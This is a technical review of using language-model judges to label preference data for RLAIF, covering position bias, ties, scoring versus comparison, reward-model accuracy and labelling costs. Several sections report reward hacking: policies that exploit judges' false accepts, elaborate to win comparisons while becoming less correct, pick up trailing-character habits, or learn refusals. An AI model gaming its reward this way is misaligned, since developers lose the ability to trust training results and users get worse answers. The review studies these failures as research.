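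These results are compatible with Landesberg's because the two studies measure different failures. Landesberg counted ties on pairs where the reference measure had a preference, so a tie was a missed difference, whereas Tripathi and colleagues counted ties on pairs that were equal by design, so a tie was the correct answer. A judge that ties on most pairs will do badly on Landesberg's test and well on Tripathi's. Which failure matters more depends on where the responses come from. Responses from two different models usually differ in style as well as quality, which gives a comparison more opportunity to go wrong. Two samples from the same policy are closer in style, so ties are probably the bigger problem. In a small pilot by Landesberg with four samples from one model for each of 24 prompts, 69.4% of pairs tied.

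### Verdicts on nearly equal responses

A comparison can also produce a winner when the judge has almost no basis for choosing one. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges on 29 pairs of good responses. Each judge compared each pair 50 times, in random order, and rated each response 50 times on a ten-point scale.

The average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet the judges still picked winners. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority verdict for that pair. A few pairs accounted for most of this disagreement. The median rate across pairs was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 8 of the 29 pairs were above 20% for each judge. A majority vote needed 11 calls on average to match the 50-call verdict 95% of the time.

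The small score gaps don't prove that the responses were equally good. Both sets averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room for the better one to score higher, and the expected-score results show that small differences can be informative. Yagubyan also uses the same tallies of A and B to calculate the flip rate and to claim that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first position on 72% of questions. This is a problem because, when the order is random, A can mean a particular response or the first position, but not both. If it means a response, the 72% doesn't measure position bias. If it means a position, a low flip rate shows that the judge kept choosing the same position whichever response was there, which is worse than instability.

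On either interpretation, one verdict on a close pair is weak evidence. Setting the temperature to 0 made the verdicts more consistent, but consistent verdicts can still be arbitrary. For training data, dropping the pairs on which repeated verdicts disagree is usually better than paying for 11 calls to settle each one.

### Position bias and how to correct it

The standard correction for position bias is to judge each pair twice, with the responses swapped, and average the results. If the judge returns only written verdicts, the developer keeps the pairs in which the same response wins both times and treats the rest as ties. Lee and colleagues found that the same position won both times in 18% of cases with their largest judge, 21% with the middle one and 56% with the smallest, so a single call per pair to the smallest judge would have produced mostly labels that depended on the order.

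Newer judges still have this bias, though they don't always favor the same position. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had four judges compare 12 models' responses with those of a fixed baseline model, in both orders. A model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, and for one model the difference reached 25 points. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports mostly the opposite for three judges on the SummEval dataset of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders in 794 cases, and the first in both orders in only one. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Lopsided counts suggest bias because random error would have split these cases about evenly.

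A cheaper option is to call the judge once per pair and randomise the order. This stops the bias from favouring one source of responses, as it would if the code always put the larger model's response first. But when the order decides the verdict, the label is still right only about half the time. Anand's audit of papers that use a judge to compare models found that only 15.9% reported controlling the order.

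Judging both orders doesn't correct other biases, as the 35% flip rate in Tripathi and colleagues' order-balanced test shows.

Scoring one response at a time avoids position bias between responses, but the order of the instructions can still affect the scores. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges favour scores listed at particular positions in the rubric, and that the order of the criteria also shifts the scores. For most models, a few random orderings were enough to reduce the error. This bias probably harms preference labels less than the scores themselves, because a shift that affects both responses equally cancels out when the developer compares their scores. Rating several responses in one call, as UltraFeedback did, can bring back position bias between responses.

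### Where the evidence conflicts

Strong judges seem to gain more from comparisons than weak ones do. In Wang and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, GPT-4o reached 90.5% by comparing responses and 88.0% by scoring them separately. Smaller judges did better by scoring. At best, Llama-3.1-8B reached 74.2% by comparing and 79.3% by scoring, while Mistral-7B reached 63.9% and 72.1%. When Mistral saw both responses in one prompt and gave each a score, it reached 71.0% on RewardBench, which was better than comparing but slightly worse than separate scoring. On MT-Bench, the same method reached 80.4%, against 74.0% for separate scoring. Small models have improved since then, so these figures don't show how strong a judge must be today to do better by comparing.

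Comparisons also make the choice of judge matter less, at least for ranking whole models. Anand estimated how reliable one judge's ranking could become with unlimited prompts, on a scale where 1 means the choice of judge makes no difference. Ratings on a generic scale from 0 to 5 reached 0.80 to 0.93 with current judges, depending on the prompts. Comparisons reached 0.986, though in a much smaller experiment. Better rating instructions narrowed the gap. On MT-Bench, replacing the generic rubric with the benchmark's own template, ten-point scale and reference answers raised the figure from 0.62 to 0.80. These results don't carry over directly to labelling. A ranking averages over many prompts, so errors partly cancel, but each error in a preference dataset becomes a wrong label.

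The sharpest conflict is within Landesberg's study. Comparing responses clearly worked better than scoring them one at a time on the 7,000 separate pairs, but it worked worse in a pilot where the judge picked the best of four responses by comparing all six pairs. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26.2% of the possible improvement over a random pick with single scores and 12.3% with comparisons. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 79.8% and 68.6%. Neither sample is large, and the pilot's figures can't be compared with those from the main study, where GPT-5's single scores achieved only 21.0%.

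The published numbers aren't enough to settle this conflict, but it matters for pipelines that keep the best and worst of several responses. A judge that does well on isolated pairs may not find the best of four or five responses.

### A test on a few hundred pairs

Results depend heavily on the judge and on how close the responses are, so developers should test both methods on their own data before labelling all of it. A random sample of about 300 of the pairs that the pipeline will label is enough. Adding easy pairs makes the judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful responses to the main test, the same judge's agreement on decided pairs rose from 67.6% to 88.2%.

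The steps are as follows:

1. Have people mark the better response in each pair, without seeing the judge's output.
2. Have the judge score each response separately. Save both the most likely score and the expected score, which come from the same call.
3. Have the judge compare each pair in both orders, and record which position won each time.
4. Count the ties, the pairs on which the swap changed the winner, and the pairs on which the judge agreed with people.

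Some invented results for 300 pairs show how to read the counts:

| | Most likely score | Expected score | Comparison, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label (tie or swap flip) | 120 (40%) | 0 | 54 (18%) |
| Agrees with people, where there is a label | 135 of 180 (75%) | 207 of 300 (69%) | 192 of 246 (78%) |
| Agrees with people, counting no label as half | 65% | 69% | 73% |

The middle row alone can mislead because each method leaves out different pairs, usually the hardest ones. The last row compares all three methods on the same 300 pairs. With that many pairs, chance can move each figure by about 5 points either way, so a gap of 2 or 3 points is no reason to prefer one method.

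Whether to drop the 54 swap flips depends on which position won them. If one position won nearly all of them, the judge has a position bias, and a different prompt or judge may recover many of those pairs. If the wins split about evenly, the responses are probably too close for this judge to rank, and dropping the pairs is the better choice.

The choice then depends on how many prompts the developer has. If there are plenty, losing 40% of pairs to ties matters little, and the best method is the one whose labels are most often right. A developer with few prompts may do better with a method that keeps more of the pairs, such as expected scores, even if its labels are somewhat noisier.

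## Testing the labels against people and against the trained model

A pilot on a few hundred pairs shows how often a judge agrees with people. Developers want the labels to produce a better policy, though, and agreement with people predicts that only loosely. Two later tests come closer to measuring it. After training a reward model on the labels, a developer can measure its accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs where it gives the higher reward to the response people preferred. After training the policy, the developer can have people compare its responses with those of the starting model. Each test costs more than the one before it, and the results can conflict.

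### RLAIF against RLHF

Lee and colleagues ran all three tests. For summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, they trained policies that differed only in whether humans or a model judge had labelled the preference pairs. Every policy started from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in its family, and the judge was the much larger PaLM 2 L. They trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on the judge's labels for the same pairs, then trained the policies with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO.

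For summarization and helpfulness, human raters ranked the responses of several policies to the same prompt, with no ties allowed. The team collected about 2,000 such sets across the study, each rated by three people. For harmlessness, the raters marked each response as harmless or harmful instead of ranking them, because many responses were equally safe.

| Share of comparisons won | Summarization | Same, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Same, adjusted for length |
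|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The raters found 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. The difference between AI and human labels is statistically significant only on this last task. The task also measures only harmlessness, so a policy that refused every request would have scored 100%.

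The length adjustment matters most for summarization. The SFT model's summaries averaged 132 characters, while those from RLAIF and RLHF averaged 164 and 161. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. This removed more than half of the advantage over SFT. The adjustment is rough and may remove too much, since a longer summary can be better because it covers more of the post. Training on human labels lengthened the summaries about as much as training on AI labels did, so any bias toward length in the model judge can't be the only cause of the increase.

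The team also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but left it out of the main results. After the length adjustment, neither RLHF nor RLAIF improved meaningfully on SFT there. The main results therefore cover only tasks where preference training helped.

For summarization, direct RLAIF, which uses the judge's 1-to-10 scores as the reward, did slightly better than the usual method of training a reward model on the judge's labels. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the direct RLAIF policy beat SFT 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained with a reward model. It also won 60% of head-to-head comparisons between the two (56% after adjusting for length). Both methods used PaLM 2 XS as the judge, so the difference comes from removing the reward model. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model had lost some of the judge's knowledge and also went stale during training.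 For helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat SFT 66% of the time even though the judge and the starting policy were the same model.

### When the three tests disagree

The summarization results, put side by side, rank the labels differently at each stage:

| Source of the labels | Human agreement | Reward-model accuracy | Policy's win rate against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L, short instructions | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% |
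| PaLM 2 L, detailed instructions and reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% or 71% |
| PaLM 2 XS, detailed instructions and reasoning | 62.7% | 66.4% | 68% |
| People | – | 79.3% | 73% |

The second row has two win rates because the paper reports 71% for that recipe in its main comparison and 67% in a separate one, so differences of about four points between rows may not mean much.

Lee and colleagues compared policies trained on the two sets of PaLM 2 L labels. The labels produced with better instructions agreed with humans 1.9 points more often, and raters preferred the policy trained on them in 59% of comparisons (55% after adjusting for length). However, the reward model trained on those labels was 3.7 points less accurate, so a developer who chose by reward-model accuracy would have deployed the policy that raters liked less.

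This is a single pair of policies, and Lee and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from it. Two training runs on identical labels can also produce policies of different quality, so part of the 59% may be due to chance. The PaLM 2 XS labels add to the doubt because they differed from people's choices on more than a third of the pairs, yet the policy trained on them did about as well against SFT as those trained on much better labels.

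Other studies have also found that a reward model's accuracy only loosely predicts the quality of the policy it trains. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured a weak positive correlation in a synthetic setting, where reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones, on tests of relevance, factuality and completeness. Its reward models were built on Longformer, a small model from 2020, and other models scored the policies, so the result may not hold for current systems.

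A reward model's accuracy can mislead for two reasons. First, it is usually measured on pairs of responses that other models wrote, while the policy is trained on rewards for its own responses, so those are the rewards that need to be reliable. Second, accuracy counts only whether the order is right, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap. Suppose two reward models both rank a pair correctly, one with a gap of 0.01 and the other with a gap of 0.3. By the formula behind DPO, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better response by e^(gap/β). At β = 0.1, that is about 1.1 for the first reward model and 20 for the second, so the first barely changes the policy even though both are equally accurate on the pair.

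The kind of error in the labels also matters. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of pairs. If the errors are random, a reward model can still learn the right order, but with a smaller gap of about 1.4 points of reward, because σ(1.4) is 0.8. If the errors all fall on pairs where the worse response is longer, the reward model learns to reward length. Human agreement is 80% in both cases. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as biased but not very noisy, which would make systematic errors more common than random ones in judge-labelled data.

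*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) recommends choosing a judge by its biases as well as by its agreement with people. Three of the four judges it examined favoured longer responses, while the fourth, Skywork, did not. The human labels are also an imperfect standard. Earlier research on the summarization data that Lee and colleagues used found that human raters agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time, so a judge that disagrees with one rater on a quarter of pairs may be doing as well as another person would.

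### Does the gain come from a stronger judge?

The main objection to RLAIF concerns the baseline that researchers compare it with. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noticed that many open models were trained on responses from GPT-3.5 during SFT and then on preferences from GPT-4. The second stage improved the models, but it was also the first to use the stronger model. The researchers asked what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the SFT responses instead.

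Both versions used the same prompts, which were single-turn instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In the RLAIF version, each base model was first fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, GPT-4 compared a response from GPT-3.5 with one from the fine-tuned model, and the model then trained on the resulting pairs using DPO. In the other version, the base model was fine-tuned on GPT-4's responses to all the prompts, with no preference training.

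For almost every base model, RLAIF raised win rates by more than 10 points over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GPT-3.5's responses. But SFT on GPT-4's responses did at least as well as RLAIF for all of them. When GPT-4 supplied both the SFT responses and the preferences, the preference stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

A toy problem in the paper suggests why. It has 100 possible responses, ranked by quality. The strong model's responses cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the strong model moves the student to about the 80th. Preference training on pairs of the student's own responses can only favour the better ones among them, however good the judge is, and very few of the student's responses are near the 80th percentile.

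The base model also limited the gains. Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B on preference pairs built from Mistral 7B's responses, and Mistral on pairs built from Llama's. Mistral's win rate was 68.5% with Llama's pairs and 71.1% with its own, while Llama's was 47.6% with Mistral's pairs and 45.0% with its own. Swapping the data changed each win rate by only 2.6 points, so Llama's preference pairs probably don't explain its weak results.

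No people took part in the evaluation. The model that had judged the training pairs also judged the test results, using the same prompt, by comparing each policy's responses to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. Sharma and colleagues expected this to help RLAIF, since the policy had trained on exactly those preferences, and regard the result as more striking for that reason. But it may also have helped imitation, because GPT-4 may rate a model that has learned to write like GPT-4 more highly for its style alone. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that labels and critiques from GPT-4 favour GPT-4's own text, and that judges trained on them acquire the same preference. The experiment therefore shows that a strong SFT baseline can erase RLAIF's apparent advantage, but not how human raters would have ranked the two.

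A stronger judge also does not explain some of the gains elsewhere. In the helpful dialogue test of direct RLAIF, the judge was the starting policy itself, so imitating it could hardly have helped. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) reports improved policies from judges as small as the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Each judge first answered the prompt, then used its answer as a reference for criticising the candidate responses, much as later judges used references from GPT-4o.

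Sharma and colleagues argue that using an AI judge in a procedure designed for human raters can be a poor use of a strong model. They don't extend this argument to human feedback, because people find comparing responses easier than writing good ones. They also expect AI feedback to work better when the response pairs contain enough good responses and the labels are accurate.

Before crediting a gain to preference labels, a developer should also have the judge answer the same prompts and train an SFT model on its answers as a baseline. If that model matches the RLAIF policy, the labels aren't worth the extra complexity. Training on the judge's answers stops being an alternative once the policy is about as capable as the best available judge, because there is no better model to imitate.

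### Tasks on which AI labels fail

Averages over a mixed set of prompts can also hide tasks for which the judge's labels are nearly worthless. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, a study from the Chinese company Tencent, had GPT-3.5 label nine responses to each of 18,500 Chinese and English prompts. The judge reasoned before scoring and saw every pair in both orders. People then checked about 500 pairs from each main category:

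| Type of prompt | Correct labels, basic method | Correct labels, with answer checking |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% | 78% |
| Maths | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 57% | 57% |
| All | 59% | 68% |

On multiple-choice questions, the judge did no better than chance. It often couldn't solve the problem itself, and it gave higher scores to detailed, well-presented answers whether or not they were right.

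The policy, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, learned to produce responses that the judge preferred. Li and colleagues then asked people which response they preferred on 240 prompts, and whether each response met the basic requirements of being honest, harmless and helpful. After basic RLAIF, the policy won 58% of preference comparisons with the SFT model it started from, but the share of its responses that met the basic requirements fell from 62.9% to 58.3%.

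Two of the test cases show how both can happen, since training had taught the RLAIF policy to elaborate. One asks for the total cost of a 25-dollar haircut with a 15% tip. Both models gave the right answer, and the RLAIF policy won because it also showed the calculation. The other asks for the next line of a classical Chinese poem. The SFT model gave only that line. The RLAIF policy also explained the poem at length and got details wrong, so raters marked its response unsatisfactory.

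The drop in satisfaction amounts to 11 of the 240 prompts, which could be chance, but two other results make it more credible. Satisfaction kept falling as training went on, to 54.6% at a late checkpoint. The average score on four benchmarks of knowledge, maths and coding also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps, while the reward continued to rise, so a developer tracking only the reward would have missed the decline.

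The paper's remedy, Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback, treats different kinds of prompt differently. For maths and multiple-choice questions, the judge first checks each response's final answer against a known solution, which most public datasets already include. A correct response beats an incorrect one, two incorrect responses tie, and the judge compares the reasoning only when both are correct. This procedure added about a tenth to the cost of labelling. The resulting policy kept most of the preference gain (57%), while satisfaction rose to 65%. The benchmark average after 360 steps was still 47.3.

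Even here, better labels did not consistently lead to better skills. Label accuracy for maths rose by 24 points, yet the hybrid policy did not improve on GSM8K, a test of school maths, while the basic policy improved slightly. Coding scores became more stable although the coding labels had not changed. Li and colleagues conclude that accurate labels mainly protected the model's general ability. Both policies declined with enough training.

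Current judges are far ahead of GPT-3.5, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The underlying weakness has changed less, because a judge that can't solve a problem still has trouble telling a right answer from a convincing wrong one. For this reason, it helps to measure the judge's agreement with people separately for each type of prompt, and to check answers directly wherever solutions exist. Li and colleagues suggest unit tests for code.

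### Biases that pass from judge to policy

A policy trained on a judge's verdicts can also learn unintended habits. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a policy rewarded by a judge learned to refuse where several judges shared a doubt, and that combining the judges into a jury did not remove the problem. The paper also cites two other 2026 studies in which policies trained against judges without reference answers learned to exploit false accepts, the wrong answers that a judge marks as right.

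*Judging the Judges* (2026), which studied training with several judges and a written rubric, found that combining judges into a jury reduced their individual biases but not the ones they shared. The paper also tested a filter that drops the responses on which the judges disagree most, and warns that it may drop cases where only one judge correctly spots a safety problem. Any pipeline that keeps only unanimous labels runs this risk, so it may be safer to have a person read a sample of the discarded pairs before deleting them.

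Human raters won't catch every problem in the trained model, because they share some of the judge's weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes earlier findings that rich formatting and fake references sway people as well as models. If a judge has rewarded invented citations, raters who don't look them up may prefer the resulting policy and report an improvement.

Some of these habits are easy to measure without a judge. A developer can give the policy the same few hundred prompts before and after training, then compare the average length, the share of responses with headings or lists, the number of citations that don't lead to a source, and the share of harmless requests it refuses. A large change in any of these is a reason to examine the training pairs that caused it, even if the win rate has gone up.

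Measuring the win rate takes more comparisons than many teams expect. A developer needs about 800 to have a good chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, the length-adjusted figure for the better of the two PaLM 2 prompts. Also asking raters whether each response is acceptable, as Li and colleagues did, adds little work and can show that a policy has become more appealing but less correct.

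## What the labels cost in money, computation and human work

People still run the final comparisons in an RLAIF project, so the budget has two parts that grow differently. The judge's bill rises with every example. Much of the human work, such as writing the criteria and testing the trained policy, costs about the same for 5,000 pairs as for 500,000. A full estimate also includes producing the responses:

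cost = judge calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + generating the responses + human work

Input tokens are the instructions, the prompt and the response or responses given to the judge in one call. Output tokens are everything the judge generates, including any reasoning. Commercial services price the two separately, and an output token usually costs several times more than an input token.

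### A 2023 estimate and what it leaves out

Lee and colleagues worked out the judge's part of this formula for their Reddit summaries. The judge read about 830 tokens per call and wrote a rationale of about 61. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens at the time, and each pair took two calls, one for each order:

2 × (830 × $0.03/1,000 + 61 × $0.06/1,000) = $0.057

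For the human price they used Google Cloud's labelling service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words for classification. A post and its two summaries came to 304 words:

304/50 × $0.11 = $0.67

On these figures, a human label costs almost twelve times as much as a GPT-4 label. Labelling all 92,000 pairs would have cost about $5,300 with GPT-4 and $62,000 with people.

The estimate could be off in either direction. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4's prices, although PaLM 2 produced their labels. They also counted one call per order, although a judge that writes a rationale before its verdict reads the prompt twice. A service that billed both readings in full would have charged about $0.11 per pair. A developer can avoid the second reading by having the judge write the rationale and verdict in one call. The $0.67 for human labeling buys one person's opinion. Three opinions per pair, as in the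 paper's final evaluation, would cost about $2. The Google figure is what the service charged customers, so the raters' earnings can't be worked out from it.

Lee and colleagues note that they left out the costs of training the raters, paying experts instead of crowdworkers, and setting up the judge. Expert pay could change the comparison most. If a doctor paid $120 an hour took five minutes to compare two answers to a medical question, that label would cost $10, and 92,000 of them would cost $920,000.

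A model judge saves the most money in fields such as medicine, law and employment, but its mistakes also do the most harm there. Lee and colleagues consider experts trained to follow strict labelling policies the gold standard in these fields. A developer who can't afford experts for the whole dataset can still pay them to label a few hundred pairs to test the judge. At $10 a pair, 300 pairs cost $3,000.

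### The same pair at 2026 prices

OpenAI still sells the 2023 version of GPT-4 at its 2023 price, which makes it easy to compare with newer models. The table applies the standard rates on OpenAI's *Pricing* page, as of 21 September 2026, to the same pair. It again assumes two calls of 830 input tokens. Current models often reason at length before answering, so the last two columns assume the judge writes 1,000 tokens per call instead of 61.

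| Judge | Input / output price per million tokens | 61 tokens written per call | 1,000 tokens written | 1,000 tokens, batch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $30 / $60 | 5.7¢ | – | – |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10 | 0.54¢ | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | 0.05¢ | 0.27¢ | 0.14¢ |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | 0.91¢ | 4.7¢ | 2.3¢ |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 2.3¢ | 11.7¢ | 5.8¢ |

The batch rate is half the standard rate and suits jobs whose results aren't needed immediately. Sol's price is promotional, and OpenAI has promised it only until 21 November.

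With short outputs, GPT-4 costs more than any of the newer judges, from 2.5 times as much as Astra to about 120 times as much as Luna. With long reasoning, Astra, the strongest model, loses that advantage. It costs 11.7 cents per pair, twice the 2023 estimate, and a human label at $0.67 costs less than six times as much. At the batch rate, the human label costs more than ten times as much as Astra. At the standard rate, Astra would have to write about 6,500 tokens per call before a pair cost as much as the human label. These ratios are approximate because they compare 2026 prices for judges with a 2023 price for people.

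The 1,000-token figure is an assumption, and actual lengths vary with the model and its settings. OpenAI generally charges the same rate per token at every reasoning level, so a higher level costs more only because the model generates more tokens. Fifty trial calls are enough for a reasonable estimate of the length.

Longer reasoning is worth paying for only if it improves the labels, and it often doesn't. When Wang and colleagues had judges score responses and used the expected scores, leaving out the reasoning gave higher accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. Reasoning helped the smaller judges when they had to name the better response directly. The judges were GPT-4o and three small open models, which wrote only brief explanations, so the result may not hold for models trained to reason at length. A pilot can run the same judge at its lowest and highest reasoning levels and compare how well each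 agrees with human labels, to show whether the extra cost is justified.

Services also charge less for input they have recently processed, which reduces the cost of repeating the judge's instructions in every call. OpenAI's price for such cached input on Astra is a tenth of the normal one. Anthropic charges between a fortieth and a tenth of its normal price, depending on the model, and applies its batch discount as well. In the Reddit example, the post and summaries probably account for about 400 of the prompt's 830 tokens, and the instructions make up the rest. Caching 400 tokens per call would save about 0.7 cents per pair with Astra. That is almost a third of the cost when the judge writes 61 tokens, but about 6% when it writes 1,000. Caching works only if the instructions come first in the prompt, and some services don't cache short ones.

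None of these prices account for pairs that the developer later discards. Dropping the 18% of pairs on which the largest PaLM 2 judge favoured the same position both times would raise the 2023 price from 5.7 to 7.0 cents per kept label. At the smallest judge's rate of 56%, the price per kept label would more than double. This is the right price for comparing judges, though a weak judge may still be cheaper after the correction.

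A developer who runs an open judge on rented GPUs pays by the hour, so the cost depends on how many tokens the machine processes per second. Labelling the 92,000 pairs requires reading and writing about 164 million tokens. If a machine costs $10 an hour and handles 5,000 tokens a second (both invented figures), the job takes about nine hours and costs about $90. Writing a token takes longer than reading one, so long reasoning raises the cost here too.

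### What $10,000 bought for Tulu 3

Larger projects often rate more than two responses per prompt. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that GPT-4o's ratings for Tulu 3 cost about $10,000. The dataset has about 271,000 prompts, so rating the responses to each prompt cost about 3.7 cents.

A rough calculation with assumed lengths gives a similar figure. Suppose GPT-4o rates four responses per prompt on Tulu 3's four criteria, and that a prompt takes 200 tokens, a scoring guide 400, each response 400, and each rating 50 tokens to write. The cost then depends on whether one call covers all four responses or only one:

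| | All four responses per call | One response per call |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per prompt | 4 | 16 |
| Input tokens per call | 2,200 | 1,000 |
| Output tokens per call | 200 | 50 |
| Cost per prompt | 3.0¢ | 4.8¢ |
| Cost for 271,000 prompts | $8,100 | $13,000 |

Geng and colleagues' figure falls between the two totals. Making four times as many calls raises the cost by only 60%, because each call is shorter. The number of calls is therefore a poor way to compare the cost of methods that put different amounts of text in each call.

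Human ratings on this scale would cost about 80 times as much as the $10,000. A prompt and four responses of these lengths total about 1,350 words, which would cost almost $3 at Google's 2023 rate. For 271,000 prompts, that comes to about $800,000, even if each rater covers all four criteria in a single reading.

A small laboratory would not have spent $800,000 on human labels, so the $10,000 is a new expense for it. It may also have to pay again whenever it changes the scoring guide or the policy. Five versions of the dataset at this price would cost $50,000.

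Experiments on the judge can also take more calls than the final labelling. Lee and colleagues tested averaging 16 rationales, without success, using 32 calls per pair at each of four temperatures. If they used their full test set each time, the experiment took roughly 450,000 calls, compared with 184,000 to label all 92,000 pairs once. Testing a few hundred pairs first would have taken about a tenth as many calls and would probably have revealed a drop in agreement with humans as large as the one at the highest temperature.

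Generating the responses adds to the cost. At the lengths assumed above, four responses from GPT-4o would cost 1.8 cents per prompt, more than half the cost of rating them in four calls. On a developer's own hardware, the cost depends heavily on the model's size, because the computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Geng and colleagues estimate that replacing Tulu 3's strong response models with a 3-billion-parameter model cut the computation for generating data to about 6% of the original. A developer who wants responses from the policy itself can't make this substitution.

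### More responses per prompt

Single-response scoring takes k calls to the judge for k responses to a prompt. Pairwise comparison of every pair takes k(k−1)/2 calls, or k(k−1) if each pair is judged in both orders. The table also gives the input tokens per prompt, assuming 600 tokens for the prompt and instructions and 400 for each response.

| Responses per prompt | Single scores | Comparisons, both orders | Input tokens, scores | Input tokens, comparisons |
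|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2,000 | 2,800 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 4,000 | 16,800 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 | 8,000 | 78,400 |
| 16 | 16 | 240 | 16,000 | 336,000 |

With two responses per prompt, scoring and comparing take the same number of calls and cost nearly the same. With sixteen, comparing takes 15 times as many calls and 21 times as much input. At GPT-4o's standard price, the input for 10,000 prompts with sixteen responses each would cost about $400 for scores and $8,400 for comparisons.

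Much of that money would buy information that training doesn't use. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, but a pipeline that keeps only the best and worst responses needs just one of those pairs, and Tulu 3 reports that taking more pairs from the same prompts didn't help DPO. Comparing every pair is easiest to justify for two to four responses. With more responses, it makes more sense to score each one separately or use one of the methods that pick a few pairs to compare.

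### Labelling once or judging throughout training

Lee and colleagues made 184,000 comparisons to label 92,000 pairs, two for each pair, and then ran reinforcement learning without the judge. They point out that this makes a large judge more affordable, because the developer pays for each label only once.

In direct RLAIF, the number of calls depends instead on the length of training. The summarization prompts came from a set of 123,000 Reddit posts, with about 5% held out and about 117,000 left for training. Lee and colleagues trained their policies for eight passes over the data. At one response per post on each pass, training would require about 935,000 scores, five times the number of comparisons. This estimate assumes that the direct RLAIF policy ran the full schedule.

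The difference in price is smaller, because a scoring call contains only one summary and the judge writes only a number. If each scoring call has 500 input tokens and one output token, the 935,000 scores would cost about $1,200 with GPT-4o. The 184,000 comparisons, with their short rationales, would cost about $500.

Judges that reason before scoring make direct RLAIF much more expensive. If GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,000 tokens before each of the 935,000 scores, scoring would cost about $20,600. Labelling the 92,000 pairs with the same amount of reasoning would cost about $4,300, or half that at the batch rate. Direct RLAIF can't practically use the batch rate, because the next training step can't start until the scores arrive.

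With 128 responses per step, as in the paper, the full schedule has about 7,300 steps. Waiting two seconds for the judge's scores at each step adds about four hours to the run. Waiting 30 seconds adds about 61 hours, and the GPUs that train the policy may sit idle for much of that time. Some reinforcement learning algorithms sample several responses to each prompt. With sixteen samples per prompt, the run would need about 15 million scores instead of 935,000.

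A developer can also reuse the same preference labels or reward model to train several policies with different settings, such as five policies with different drift penalties. Direct RLAIF would need about 4.7 million scores for the five runs. Even if the reward model became stale and the developer labelled a second set of 92,000 pairs from a newer policy, the total would be only 368,000 comparisons.

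Direct RLAIF still makes sense when the judge is small and outputs a single number, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments. A lab that already has a fast judge on its own machines may spend less on the extra scores than on building and maintaining a reward model.

### The work that people still do

RLAIF replaces the people who label the bulk of the training data, but people still have to write the criteria, choose any worked examples for the prompt, and label a validation set for testing the judge. Labelling 300 pairs at Google's 2023 rate would cost about $200, or $600 with three raters per pair. A set of 3,500 pairs, about as large as those Lee and colleagues took from existing datasets, would cost about $2,300.

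People also need to read some of the labels and the trained policy's responses. To choose each final policy, Lee and colleagues first picked four checkpoints with high rewards. A language model then compared each checkpoint's responses with those of the SFT model, and the researchers read a dozen examples themselves. Summaries from the trained policies often ended in stray periods or spaces, perhaps because the reward model scored such endings higher. The researchers wrote code to remove these characters before the human evaluation.

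That evaluation was the largest piece of human work. It covered about 2,000 sets of roughly three responses, with three raters for each, or about 18,000 ratings in total. If every set was about as long as a Reddit post with three summaries, the evaluation would have cost around $4,400 at Google's rate. That is close to the $5,300 for labelling all 92,000 pairs with GPT-4 in 2023, and about nine times the cost of labelling them with GPT-4o now. As model judges get cheaper, human evaluation takes up a growing share of the budget. If another model judge replaces the human raters, the final test may share the biases of the training labels.

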